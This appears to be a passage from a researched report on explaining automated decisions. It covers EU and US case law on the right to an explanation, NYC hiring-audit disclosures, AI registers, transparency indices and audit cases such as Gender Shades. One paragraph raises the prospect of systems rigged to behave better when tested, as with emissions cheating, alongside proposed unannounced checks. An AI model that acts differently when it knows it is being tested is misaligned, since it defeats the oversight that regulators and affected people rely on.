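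Results also varied between the juries. In the recruitment case, the Manchester jurors split evenly between the three systems, while 14 of the 18 in Coventry chose System B. Because the groups were so small, the large gap between medicine and criminal justice is much better evidence than the exact votes. That gap supports van der Veer and colleagues' recommendation that policymakers set different rules for different fields, but it doesn't show that patients would be content with no explanation if an equally accurate system could give one.

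### One record with separate views

Explanations written separately for different groups might contradict one another. In *Understanding-First AI Engineering*, Zhu, Lu and Ding (2026) of CSIRO, Australia's national science agency, propose drawing every explanation from the same record. They want developers to decide at the start who should understand what about a system and why, even when its results don't need human checking.

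The design has five components. One produces results, another verifies them, and a third applies them and records what happens. A fourth provides explanations and exercises for learning. The fifth is a shared set of records that the other four read and add to. It includes evidence, assumptions, failed attempts and known limits.

Zhu and colleagues add five patterns, or reusable solutions, which developers can choose from:

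- **Parallel learning workflow:** people practise on recorded or simulated work while the real system keeps running.
- **Separate explanatory model:** a simpler model explains a complex one and comes with a statement of where it is unreliable.
- **Branch and compare goals:** people explore the consequences of different goals before anyone changes the system's actual goal.
- **Shared evidence with audience-specific views:** each group gets its own account, with links to the same evidence.
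- **Distributed expertise with tested handover:** a new team has to show that it understands a system's limits before it takes over.

Suppose a lender used the fourth pattern for the applicant who had missed a payment and switched banks. The record would contain her file, the model version, and the reruns showing that the lender would have approved her without either one. Her letter would state those two facts and explain how to dispute them. The clerk's screen would list the documents that could prove an entry wrong. A regulator would see how often switching banks had changed the decision across all applicants. Like the standard forms at the Berkeley zoology museum, the record would let each group use the same facts for its own purposes.

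The accounts could still diverge. Someone might shorten the applicant's letter to "missed payment" and leave out the change of bank. Zhu and colleagues consider a similar case, in which a public summary omits uncertainty that the technical version includes. They answer that every claim can be traced to the record, so a named person can compare the versions and correct or withdraw the misleading one. They accept that shared storage alone doesn't ensure this. Somebody has to be responsible for the comparison, and the applicant can't do it herself if privacy rules or trade secrets keep her from seeing the record.

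Comparing explanations drawn from the same shared record also can't reveal errors in that record. If the analyst had labelled unit 412 "missed payments" and never tested the change of bank, the letter, the clerk's screen and the regulator's report would all be incomplete in the same way. Zhu and colleagues therefore say adversarial scrutiny may require independent accounts. In the loan case, a consumer group with its own access to the model might find what the lender's analyst missed.

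The evidence for the design is two imaginary cases. In one, scientists want to know why an energy storage material degrades, while its operators need to know its safe limits. In the other, a community chooses between energy projects that produce more power and projects that preserve more land. Zhu and colleagues worked through both cases themselves, without building a system or testing anyone's understanding, and warn that this leaves them open to confirmation bias. They also found that simpler arrangements could do the same job if somebody were responsible for following up questions and correcting explanations.

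They propose ways to test understanding directly. Participants in the energy project case would explain the trade-off in an option they hadn't seen before and fairly describe a reason someone else might choose differently. A lender could likewise ask applicants who had read their letters to predict the decision on a slightly different file, such as one with the missed payment but no change of bank.

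## What courts and statutes require to be explained

In the European Union, three laws entitle people to an explanation of certain automated decisions, and American lenders must give reasons when they refuse credit. Judges who apply these laws have to decide whether an explanation is clear enough for someone without technical training. Their rulings show what a company must provide, but judges don't test whether the recipient understood it.

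### A refused phone contract

In the leading European case, an Austrian mobile phone operator refused a contract costing ten euros a month to a woman whom the court papers call CK. An automated credit assessment by another company, Dun & Bradstreet Austria, had found that she wasn't creditworthy enough. The Austrian data protection authority ordered Dun & Bradstreet to give her "meaningful information about the logic involved", as the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) requires. The company went to court, arguing that trade secrecy meant it didn't have to tell her more than it already had.

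The company had told CK that it gave certain socio-demographic data about her "equal weighting". It had also sent her a score that showed very good credit standing, which contradicted the operator's reason for refusing her. In October 2019, Austria's Federal Administrative Court found that the company had broken the law, because CK couldn't understand from this information how it had arrived at her score. The company still told her nothing more, and the City Council of Vienna, which was responsible for enforcing the ruling, decided that the company had already done enough.

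CK sued again, and the Administrative Court in Vienna appointed an expert to work out what information the company had to give her. The expert's list included her data, the mathematical formula, the value she got for each factor, and the ranges within which different data get the same value. To let CK check this information, the company would also have to list the scores it had calculated by the same rule in the six months before and after hers.

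The Vienna court asked the Court of Justice of the European Union (CJEU) how much of this the GDPR requires, whether CK must be able to verify what the company tells her, and what happens if the company claims a trade secret. The CJEU answered on 27 February 2025 in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria*.

The GDPR's rules on automated decisions cover only decisions "based solely on automated processing", so a credit agency could argue that it merely supplied a score and another company made the decision. The CJEU had already rejected this argument in December 2023, in a case about the German credit agency SCHUFA. The law firm Arthur Cox explains in *How much information needs to be provided to data subjects* that the score itself counts as an automated decision if another company "draws strongly" on it when accepting or rejecting a customer. CK could therefore demand an explanation from Dun & Bradstreet,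 although the phone operator had refused her.

### What the court accepts as an explanation

The judges began with the word "meaningful", which has different connotations in the GDPR's official languages. The Dutch word suggests that the information must be useful, the Romanian word that it must be relevant, and the Spanish word that it must be important. The English and German words can also mean that it must be easy to understand. The judges treated these meanings as complementary and concluded that CK has a right to a concise and intelligible explanation of the "procedure and principles actually applied" to her data. She must be able to understand which of her data the company used.

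Sending CK a complex formula or a detailed description of every step doesn't satisfy this duty, because neither is concise and intelligible enough. The court therefore distinguishes disclosure from explanation. The formula on the expert's list might help somebody check CK's score, but it wouldn't count as explaining the score to her. The company also can't refuse to explain on the grounds that its calculations are too complex.

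The judges suggested that a counterfactual explanation might be enough, meaning one that tells CK how far a change in her data would have led to a different result. The lender from the earlier examples could write, "We would have approved you without the missed payment, or without the change of bank." The Vienna court remains free to decide whether such a statement is enough. The CJEU did not say which counterfactual a company should choose, so a company can still pick the least embarrassing one.

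But the choice has to serve the explanation's purpose, which, according to the judgment, is mainly to let people express their point of view and contest the decision. The court's press release, *Automated credit assessment* (2025), likewise says that the explanation must enable a person to "understand and challenge" the decision.

In *Dun & Bradstreet Austria*, the CJEU held that people have a right to an explanation of both how an automated decision system works and the result in their own case. Some national courts had previously required less. An Amsterdam appeal court required only the weights that a system gives to each factor across all cases, according to Górski's *Against Explainable Artificial Intelligence In Law* (2026), which draws on Metikoš and Ausloos's survey of European cases, *The Right to an Explanation in Practice* (2025). A loan applicant might then learn that payment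 history counts for 30% of a typical score, but not whether her own missed payment made any difference.

The court was less clear about how CK could tell whether an explanation is true. She can check her personal data, because the GDPR entitles her to a copy. If the company gave the phone operator a worse assessment than the one it sent her, it must also explain the difference. But the court didn't say she must be able to verify the explanation herself. A false explanation would break the law, because it wouldn't describe the principles "actually applied", but she might never find out.

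### Trade secrets and expert readers

If a company believes that an explanation would reveal trade secrets or other people's data, it has to give the information to the data protection authority or a court, which weighs the interests on both sides and decides how much the person can see. An Austrian law normally denied access whenever it would compromise a trade secret, but the CJEU held that the GDPR doesn't allow such a general exclusion. The authority or court has to weigh the interests case by case, and its decision shouldn't leave the person with no information at all.

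This arrangement lets someone check the formula even if CK never sees it and couldn't understand it. But the process is slow. When the CJEU ruled, more than five years had passed since the Austrian court first found in her favour, and the case still had to return to the court in Vienna.

American criminal courts have also had to decide whether experts can examine secret software. In *State v. Pickett* (2021), a New Jersey appeals court considered TrueAllele, a program that estimates how strongly a mixed DNA sample points to a particular person. Prosecutors wanted to use its results in a murder case. The program has about 170,000 lines of source code, which would take eight and a half years to read full-time at ten lines an hour. The defendant could have done nothing with the code himself. The court ordered the prosecution to give it to his experts under a protective order that kept it from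 the public.

The judges let the defence argue about TrueAllele's reliability at a hearing, where experts could explain their findings in words a judge could follow. They did not find that the software was unreliable. This approach works best for rules that people wrote down, because an expert can check them for mistakes. A neural network stores what it has learned in its weights, so experts would need those as well as the source code, or at least the chance to run the network on test cases.

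Other American defendants have had less access. In *State v. Loomis* (2016), the Wisconsin Supreme Court allowed a judge to consult a COMPAS score at sentencing, although the defendant couldn't see how the tool weighed the facts about him. Górski notes that courts accepted this secrecy where the decision also had a separate rationale. But a defendant can't know how much the score influenced a judge who also gives other reasons.

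### Three European duties and an American one

In European law, the Consumer Credit Directive and the AI Act now require explanations, as the GDPR does. The directive's rule applies to lenders, and the AI Act's applies to a wider range of decisions. SmarterArticles' *The Hollow Explanation* (2026) gives the dates for the directive.

| Law | When the duty arises | What the person can get | Applies from |
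|---|---|---|---|
| GDPR, Article 15(1)(h) | A decision made solely by automated means has legal or similarly significant effects | Meaningful information about the logic involved, and about the significance and likely consequences for the person | May 2018 |
| Consumer Credit Directive, Article 18(8) | A check of creditworthiness involves automated processing of personal data | A clear explanation of the assessment, including its logic, its risks and its effect on the decision; contact with a human; a chance to respond; a review | 20 November 2026 |
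| AI Act, Article 86 | An organisation bases a decision on the output of certain high-risk AI systems, with effects the person considers harmful to their health, safety or fundamental rights | The role of the AI system in the procedure and the main elements of the decision | 2 August 2026 in the 2024 text |

A refused borrower benefits most from the new directive. Suppose a loan officer looks at a model's score, reads the file and refuses the loan. The lender could argue that the GDPR duty doesn't apply because a person made the decision, and the two sides would have to dispute how heavily the officer relied on the score. The directive's duty applies as long as automated processing was involved. The directive also entitles the borrower to respond, so she can tell a person about the botched transfer.

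Górski argues that Article 86 doesn't apply to credit scoring, because it applies only where no other European law already provides the same right. Article 86 matters more to someone whom a recruiter rejects with the help of an AI ranking. *Déjà vu?*, a legal comparison, points out that the GDPR focuses on the logic of the automated decision, while Article 86 focuses on the system's role in the procedure. An employer might have to say that the software ranked the applicant 40th, that a recruiter read only the top 20 applications, and that the ranking depended mainly on a missing qualification. In *Consumers’ right to explanation under AI decision making* (2026), the European consumer organisation BEUC calls the right essential for redress. The date in the table comes from the Act as adopted, but in November 2025 the European Commission proposed delaying the main requirements for high-risk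 systems such as recruitment software until December 2027 at the latest.

For decades, the Equal Credit Opportunity Act has required American lenders that refuse credit to give the applicant specific reasons or tell her that she can ask for them. Under Regulation B, which implements the Act, a lender can't just state that she failed to reach a qualifying score or didn't meet its internal standards. But according to the official commentary, the lender doesn't have to describe how or why a factor counted against her. For example, it may write "length of residence" without adding that she hadn't lived at her address long enough.

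The loan applicant with six months in her job might therefore receive a notice that lists "length of employment". She would learn which factor to look at, but not that a full year would have been enough. She would learn that from the counterfactual the CJEU suggested, although it might include fewer of the factors that counted.

The Act itself imposes the duty to give reasons, so regulators can change their guidance about AI, but only Congress can abolish the duty. In November 2025, the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau proposed narrowing Regulation B's rules on discrimination without removing the requirement to give reasons. Some other countries require less. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) concludes that people in India have no right to an explanation, although the country's data protection law entitles them to a summary of their data and how an organisation processes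 it.

### Whether a legal reason has to describe the computation

Several critics doubt that explanations can do what these laws expect of them. A 2026 review by Fresz, Dubovitskaya and Huber found that research meant to connect law with explainable AI mostly fails to do so, according to SmarterArticles. *How Should AI Decisions Be Explained?* (Fresz, Dubovitskaya and colleagues, 2024) concluded that different laws require explanations with different properties, and that existing methods fall short, especially on faithfulness. *An Uninterpretable Right* argues that the right to an explanation is "reassuring but ultimately misleading" because legal reasoning and machine reasoning are too different.

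Górski calls the result a "regulatory fiction", in which companies formally comply but applicants get nothing they can use, because most explanation methods serve engineers. Górski and a colleague showed lawyers passages of text in which software had highlighted the parts that mattered most to a model. The lawyers were unsure how to interpret the highlighted passages, because they were used to facts, evidence and chains of argument, and the passages contained no argument.

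Górski proposes that companies justify their decisions as well as explain them. He borrows a distinction from the philosophy of science between how someone arrives at a conclusion and how they defend it. A judge has to give the facts, the law and an argument that leads from them to the decision, but isn't expected to describe what went on in their brain during the hearing. A Polish court that relies on an expert can't justify its ruling just by saying that the expert decided the matter, and Górski thinks a bank shouldn't be able to justify a decision just by citing a score either.

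*Assessing Model-Agnostic XAI Methods against EU AI Act Explainability Requirements* (2026) also argues that a legal explanation may include more than causes. It adds that the law doesn't always require an explanation tailored to the individual and may accept one written for an "average" patient or customer.

A justification can settle questions that a description of the computation leaves open, such as whether the lender was entitled to count the change of bank against the applicant. The Consumer Credit Directive requires lenders to base assessments on relevant and accurate information about a person's income, expenses and other financial circumstances. To justify the refusal, the lender would have to argue that changing banks is relevant to whether someone can repay a loan, and the applicant could dispute this without knowing anything about neural networks.

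A lender's justification can be legally sound and have nothing to do with why the model refused a loan applicant. If the lender cites her income, which the network ignores, she could get a raise, reapply and be refused again. A respectable reason could also conceal discrimination. The network also differs from a judge in how it is corrected. If an appeal court rejects a judge's reasons, someone has to decide the case again in light of its ruling, but the network will keep applying the same weights until somebody changes them.

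The CJEU's standard offers a way to combine the two. A legal reason can leave out nearly all of the computation, but the company has to describe principles it "actually applied", so it can't substitute a better-sounding reason afterwards. One practical test is to change the input so that the stated reason no longer holds, then rerun the model and see whether the result changes. This test would become more important if lenders adopted another of Górski's ideas and had language models draft the justifications. He accepts that these models can invent facts and wants to support them with explicit logical rules, but without a check against the scoring model, they could write a convincing defence of almost any refusal.

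### A right to test the system

Stewart (2026), in *Beyond Explanation*, argues that people who want to challenge a decision need evidence more than they need better explanations. Someone who learns that her risk score was 0.73 can't verify the score, try other inputs or compare herself with similar people. Stewart collected 168 legal cases about algorithmic decisions from 2012 to 2025, and recorded how much evidence about the system the challengers had obtained. These are the results for the 120 cases that had finished:

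| Evidence obtained | Challenge succeeded | Challenge failed |
|---|---|---|
| Full (inputs, outputs, and either the system's logic or comparable cases) | 45 | 6 |
| Partial (outputs or overall patterns) | 56 | 2 |
| None | 1 | 10 |

The six challenges that failed despite full evidence were all lawsuits against online platforms. Stewart attributes these failures to Section 230, an American law that shields platforms from liability for what their users post and so can leave a challenger with no legal claim, whatever the evidence.

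The quality of the company's explanation seemed to make no difference. Challengers with evidence won more than 90% of their cases whether the explanation was detailed, vague or missing. In the four cases where challengers had a detailed explanation but no evidence, they lost.

Stewart warns that these figures don't show that evidence causes people to win, since lawyers tend to turn down cases they can't prove. An even bigger problem is that regulators' cases entered the sample as consent decrees, large settlements and formal findings, which Stewart also counts as successes. Government agencies and well-funded public interest groups brought 85 of the 109 finished cases with evidence, so much of the high success rate may come from how the cases were selected. One person classified all the cases, and the totals don't always agree. For example, Stewart names inaccessible evidence as the main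 obstacle in 126 cases, but challengers had full evidence in 52 of the 168, which leaves only 116.

Stewart's proposal doesn't depend on these percentages. It would give people a right to "counterfactual interrogation", so they could submit altered versions of their own file and see how the result changes. Freiesleben and colleagues recommend similar what-if access, but Stewart works out a procedure. A person would have 30 days after an unfavourable decision to ask for access and could make up to 50 queries. The company would have to run them on the version of the model that made the decision.

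Stewart gives the example of Maria, a 58-year-old whose job application scores 0.42 when she needs 0.60. She changes her graduation year from 1991 to 2011, and the score rises to 0.71. This gives her grounds for an appeal in which the employer has to justify the difference, though it doesn't get her the job. Under the approach the CJEU suggested, the employer could have chosen to tell her about a missing certificate instead.

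With fifty queries, a person can test all 31 combinations of five protected characteristics and have 19 left for anything else she suspects. A company might try to cheat by making its system behave better during such tests, as carmakers have done with emissions tests. Stewart proposes unannounced tests by regulators and penalties for companies that treat test queries differently.

The loan applicant could learn from her queries that changing banks had counted against her, even if her letter mentioned only the missed payment. But the model has no input for the botched transfer, so she would still need a person to consider it.

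### When the company that must explain lacks the evidence

All of these rights depend on somebody being able to reconstruct the decision. *Who is responsible when the AI is wrong?* (Jankov and Piernot, 2026) points out that the organisation with the legal duty to explain often lacks the evidence it needs. A decision may depend on a model from one company, data from another and the user's business rules. Companies often log an AI service's inputs and outputs, but not the model version, its settings, the documents it retrieved or the thresholds that applied.

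Suppose the applicant asks in October why the lender refused her in April, and the lender's supplier replaced the model in June. The lender can rerun her file on the new model and find that it would have approved her without the missed payment. But that may not be true of the model used in April. To give her a true answer, someone must have kept the old model and a record of what the lender entered. Stewart's proposal also requires this, and would put the burden of proof on companies that lose the evidence.

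Even if nobody has deleted the information, it may be split between companies. Suppose a credit agency runs the simple scorecard from the first loan example, and the lender decides which scores to accept. The applicant scores 550. Only the agency knows that she would score 580 with a full year in her job, and only the lender knows that it requires 580. Unless they share this information, neither can tell her that another six months in the job would have got her the loan.

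## What published disclosures have achieved

A right to an explanation helps one person at a time, usually after a decision has gone against them. Other laws require organisations to publish information about their systems, and some companies do so voluntarily. Several of these schemes have run long enough to show who published, who used the material and what changed. There is much less evidence about whether readers understood the material or what would have happened without it.

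### Seeing a system and being able to change it

People who call for transparency often assume that anyone who can see a system will know how it works and be able to govern it. Ananny and Crawford (2018), in *Seeing without knowing*, question both assumptions and describe ten limits of transparency. Public records can test at least five of them:

- Disclosure changes nothing if nobody has the power to make the organisation respond.
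- Organisations can hide important facts among unimportant ones.
- Disclosure often leaves individuals to find the information, interpret it and act on it.
- People can see a system's parts without understanding what they do.
- Systems change, so a description can soon be out of date.

Publication may also change the decisions themselves. In *Transparency is Surveillance*, Nguyen develops the philosopher Onora O'Neill's criticism that transparency makes people conceal their real reasons and invent others for the public. Experts often have reasons that only other experts can follow. If they must justify themselves to everyone, they may give a simpler reason that isn't the true one, or make only the decisions they can defend in simple terms.

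Nguyen makes a similar point about communities. According to the University of Toronto's *SRI Seminar Series*, he argues that some reasons are hard to explain to people who don't share the same background. For example, a loan officer who grew up among market traders might approve a trader with an irregular income because she knows this is normal in that trade. If she had to defend every approval with a public points table, she might turn the trader down.

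Nguyen accepts that transparency exposes corruption, and thinks we need both transparency and trust even though they conflict. One reply is that experts don't have to justify themselves to everyone. *Transparent to whom* (2018) argues that nobody can hold algorithms accountable without a critical audience, and that audience could include other specialists. The loan officer could give her full reasons to an auditor who understands lending, much as the defence experts in the New Jersey murder case could examine the DNA software.

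The public would then have to trust the auditor. Pamuk, in *Beyond Transparency*, objects that transparency and counterfactual explanations both leave people in a problematic relationship of dependence, and proposes explanations designed for public scrutiny instead. A more modest option is for experts to disclose their values and interests, which *Trust in Scientific Expertise and the Varying Demands of Value Transparency* examines as a way to build trust. With that disclosure, people who can't check an auditor's statistics can still consider who paid for them.

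### New York's audits of hiring software

Since July 2023, New York City has enforced Local Law 144, which covers automated tools that employers use in hiring and promotion. According to the NYC Department of Consumer and Worker Protection's *Automated Employment Decision Tools (AEDT)*, employers may not use such a tool unless it has had a bias audit within the past year, and they must publish information about the audit and notify candidates.

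The main figure in an audit is the impact ratio:

impact ratio = selection rate of one group / selection rate of the most selected group

Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues (2025), in *Auditing the Audits*, give the example of a tool that advances 50 of 100 men and 40 of 100 women. The ratio of the women's rate to the men's is 0.4 / 0.5 = 0.8. Federal agencies generally treat a ratio below 0.8 as evidence of adverse impact, but Local Law 144 sets no minimum. An employer with a ratio of 0.3 can comply just by publishing it.

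For *Null Compliance* (2024), Wright and colleagues had 155 students look for these disclosures in the autumn of 2023, spending up to 30 minutes on each employer, as a determined job seeker might. Of 391 employers, 18 had published an audit and 13 had published a notice. Students clicked through 17 to 19 pages on average and often found nothing. Some employers had put the information in a page footer or among privacy notices and diversity statements.

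These figures don't show that the other employers broke the law. The law applies only if the software substantially assists or replaces human judgement, and employers decide for themselves whether theirs does. Two companies could use the same software, and only the one that gives the software's score more weight than any other factor would have to publish an audit. Wright and colleagues call a missing audit "null compliance" because outsiders can't tell whether it is a violation. Of the 26 employers that answered a follow-up email, 23 said the law didn't apply to them.

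Wright and colleagues judged that none of the audit reports explained enough to help a job seeker who found one decide whether to apply, although they didn't test this on job seekers.

The published audits may also be unusually favourable. Only nine of the 386 impact ratios that Wright and colleagues collected were below 0.8. Several auditors said in interviews that clients had paid for an audit and then decided not to post it. One employer had removed an audit with ratios below 0.8 before the study began. A company that publishes a bad ratio gives evidence to anyone who wants to sue it for discrimination, while the maximum fine for not publishing is $1,500 per violation per day.

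Gerchick and colleagues later collected every audit they could find up to November 2024, for a total of 116. In 53% of them, at least one ratio was below 0.8. This is consistent with the earlier result because a single audit can contain dozens of ratios. But the ratios are unreliable, because 83% of the audits lacked the race or sex of some applicants. Suppose 50 more people in the example above apply without stating their sex. If all 50 are women and none advances, the women's selection rate is 40/150 and their ratio is 0.53. If all 50 advance instead, the ratio is 1.2. By this method, 70% of the published ratios could be below 0.8. The figure falls to 28% if the missing applicants resemble the others.

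Auditors can also merge data from different jobs, which can hide disparities within each job. Suppose a tool advances 50 of 100 men and 20 of 100 women for one job, and 20 of 100 men and 50 of 100 women for another. Each job has a ratio of 0.4, but the merged data show 70 of 200 men and 70 of 200 women advancing, a ratio of 1. *Algorithmic Monocultures in Hiring* (2026) points out that the city's worked example seems to merge data across jobs and even employers. Gerchick and colleagues found audits from JetBlue, Pfizer and two other companies that seemed to share some results. Another audit used applicant scores from a random number generator.

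### What the state auditor did with the published audits

Researchers at Cornell University and the American Civil Liberties Union read the disclosures and compiled lists of the audits. The city agency reviewed 32 companies from these lists and found one problem. The New York State Comptroller, who audits public bodies, checked the same companies and found at least 17 potential violations, according to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026). In a December 2025 report, the Comptroller called the city's enforcement ineffective.

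The agency had relied on complaints, but 75% of the Comptroller's test calls to the city hotline never reached it. Timko and Schmidt report in *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements* that one caller was told to complain to the employer. A low number of complaints was therefore poor evidence that employers were obeying the law. The Comptroller also found that the agency had the power to investigate on its own initiative but rarely used it. Wright and colleagues had thought it lacked that power.

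The agency agreed to adopt 10 of the Comptroller's 13 recommendations in full, including better complaint handling and closer reviews of audits. But it declined to fully investigate the potential violations or to find out why so few people complained. Timko and Schmidt work for DCI Consulting, which sells these audits and so benefits when employers expect stricter enforcement.

Enforcement may become stricter. WilmerHale's *Don’t Try This in New York City* (2026) reports that the agency has more money and staff, a new research division, and a commissioner who has made algorithmic decisions an early priority. The law firm credits the commissioner and the mayor, so there is little basis for attributing the change to the published audits. Nobody can yet tell whether the law has reduced discrimination, because there are no comparable figures for the employers that published nothing.

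### Government registers of algorithms

Governments have also published lists of the algorithms they use. The Netherlands opened a national register in December 2022, in which public bodies describe what an algorithm is for and how they use it. In 2024, the Netherlands Court of Audit asked 70 central government organisations which AI systems they used or were testing. The organisations named 433 systems, of which only 5% were in the register. The auditors could calculate this share because they asked the organisations directly, whereas the New York researchers never learned how many employers used hiring tools.

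The United Kingdom introduced a standard form for registering AI systems in 2021 and made it mandatory for central government departments in 2024. That November, *The Guardian* reported that no department had registered an AI system since the requirement began. More records followed within weeks, and Parliament's Public Accounts Committee counted 33 in January 2025. The report may have prompted some of the new records, though departments could have been preparing them already.

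New York City also relies on its agencies to report their own AI tools, according to City & State New York (2026). A city spokesperson said the annual list published in March 2026 contained a record number of tools. That could mean agencies were reporting more fully, or only that they were using more tools.

A benefit claimant can learn from a register that an algorithm exists, which she might not have suspected, and a journalist or lawyer can use an entry as a starting point. But the number of entries doesn't show whether anyone has used one to challenge a decision. And if an entry describes a fraud model in general terms, a claimant can't learn from it whether the model selected her for investigation.

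### Scores for AI companies

Since 2023, the Foundation Model Transparency Index has scored the companies that build large AI models on how much they disclose. Each company can get one point for each of 100 indicators, such as the sources of its training data, the energy it used, and its policy on deleting users' data. The latest results are in Wan, Klyman and colleagues (2025), *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index*:

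| Edition | Companies scored | Average score | How researchers got the information |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | 10 | 37 | From material already public |
| 2024 | 14 | 58 | From reports that companies submitted |
| 2025 | 13 | 41 | From companies' reports, and by their own research for six companies |

In 2025, IBM scored 95, the highest score so far, while xAI and Midjourney each scored 14. Companies disclosed least about their training data, computing power, and how people use their models.

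Part of the fall in scores since 2024 comes from changes to the index. Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025) replaced many indicators, made several stricter, and added companies with low scores. Some companies also withdrew information. In 2024, AI21 Labs disclosed how much computing power and energy it had used to train its model, but in 2025 it didn't. Stricter scoring alone probably doesn't explain the largest falls, since Meta lost 29 points and Mistral 37, while Amazon lost only two under the same new rules.

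The 2024 edition of the index showed that asking companies for information can work. They disclosed new details on an average of 16.6 indicators, probably in part to avoid looking worse than their competitors, but nobody could require them to continue. Wan and colleagues suggest that the biggest companies want to avoid very low scores but have little reason to aim for high ones. They also report that the index influenced the transparency rules for general-purpose models in the EU's AI Act, which, unlike the index, can impose duties.

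The index measures what companies disclose, mostly about how they build, test and distribute their models. A high score is therefore weak evidence that anyone can understand how a model reaches its outputs. A company could score 100 and still be unable to explain why its model recommended refusing a loan.

### Twitter's ranking code

In March 2023, Twitter, which became X later that year, published much of the code that chooses posts for users' feeds. It also published the weights in its ranking formula:

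score = sum of (weight of each reaction × predicted probability of that reaction)

Twitter's published ranking formula gave a like a weight of 0.5, a repost 1 and a reply 13.5. If a user had a 10% chance of liking a post and a 1% chance of replying to it, the like added 0.05 to the post's score and the reply added 0.135. A non-specialist could therefore see that Twitter valued replies much more than likes. But the probabilities came from a neural network with about 48 million weights of its own, and Twitter published neither those weights nor the training data, so users couldn't work out why one post appeared above another. In the experiments with ranking algorithms, people could often predict a ranking from examples, without seeing any code, if it followed a familiar idea.

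Programmers quickly found labels in Twitter's published code that marked whether a post's author was a Democrat, a Republican or the company's owner, Elon Musk. Twitter's engineers said they used the labels only to collect statistics. Musk said he hadn't known about them, and the company removed them the same day. Publication led to a change, but if the engineers were right, the change had no effect on anyone's feed. Outsiders could not check this without data on what Twitter was showing people.

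In 2023, Twitter, now X, ended the free data access that many researchers had used to study the platform. In December 2025, the European Commission fined X €120 million, partly for obstructing researchers' access to public data. In January 2026, X published code for a new ranking system built on technology from its language model Grok, so people who had studied the 2023 formula had to start again.

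### Cases in which disclosure led to a correction

Disclosure by outsiders has sometimes achieved more. In *Gender Shades* (2018), Joy Buolamwini and Timnit Gebru tested three commercial programs that guess a person's gender from a photograph of their face. All three made far more mistakes with darker-skinned women than with lighter-skinned men. In August 2018, about 15 months after the first test and six months after its results came out, Inioluwa Deborah Raji and Buolamwini repeated it for *Actionable Auditing* (2019), and added two companies that the first study hadn't named. These are the error rates for darker-skinned women:

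| Company | First test | Second test |
|---|---|---|
| Microsoft | 20.8% | 1.5% |
| Face++ | 34.5% | 4.1% |
| IBM | 34.7% | 17.0% |
| Amazon | not tested | 31.4% |
| Kairos | not tested | 22.5% |

The comparison suggests that being named made a difference, since Amazon and Kairos, which were not named in the first test, still had high error rates. It isn't proof, because nobody knows how those two would have done in that test. The researchers could not sanction anyone and never saw the companies' code, but they could measure the fault and repeat the test to see whether it was gone. Journalists reported the fault, and customers could compare the companies with their competitors. None of this required the companies to explain how their programs worked or the public to understand it.

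When the pandemic led England to cancel school exams in 2020, the exam regulator, Ofqual, used an algorithm to adjust the grades that teachers had estimated. On results day, it published a 319-page report on the method, which had lowered about 39% of A-level grades. Specialists used the report to show that students in small classes, which are more common in private schools, were more likely to keep their teachers' grades. Four days after the results, following protests and threats of legal action, the government let students have their teachers' grades if these were higher.

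Most students probably never opened the report. They could compare the algorithm's grade with their teacher's, they knew what they stood to lose from the difference, and the government could reverse the decision for everyone at once. The low grades might well have led to the same result without the report, though the report made the unfairness to large classes much easier to prove.

Both cases are well known because something changed, so they can't show how often disclosure works. They also differ from New York's hiring audits in ways that probably matter. A rejected applicant who finds an impact ratio of 0.7 doesn't know whether the software rejected her, or whether the figure includes any data from the employer she applied to. She can't rerun the audit. Local Law 144 doesn't forbid a ratio that low or let her sue over it, and when the Comptroller's staff tried to complain by telephone,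 three quarters of their calls were misrouted.
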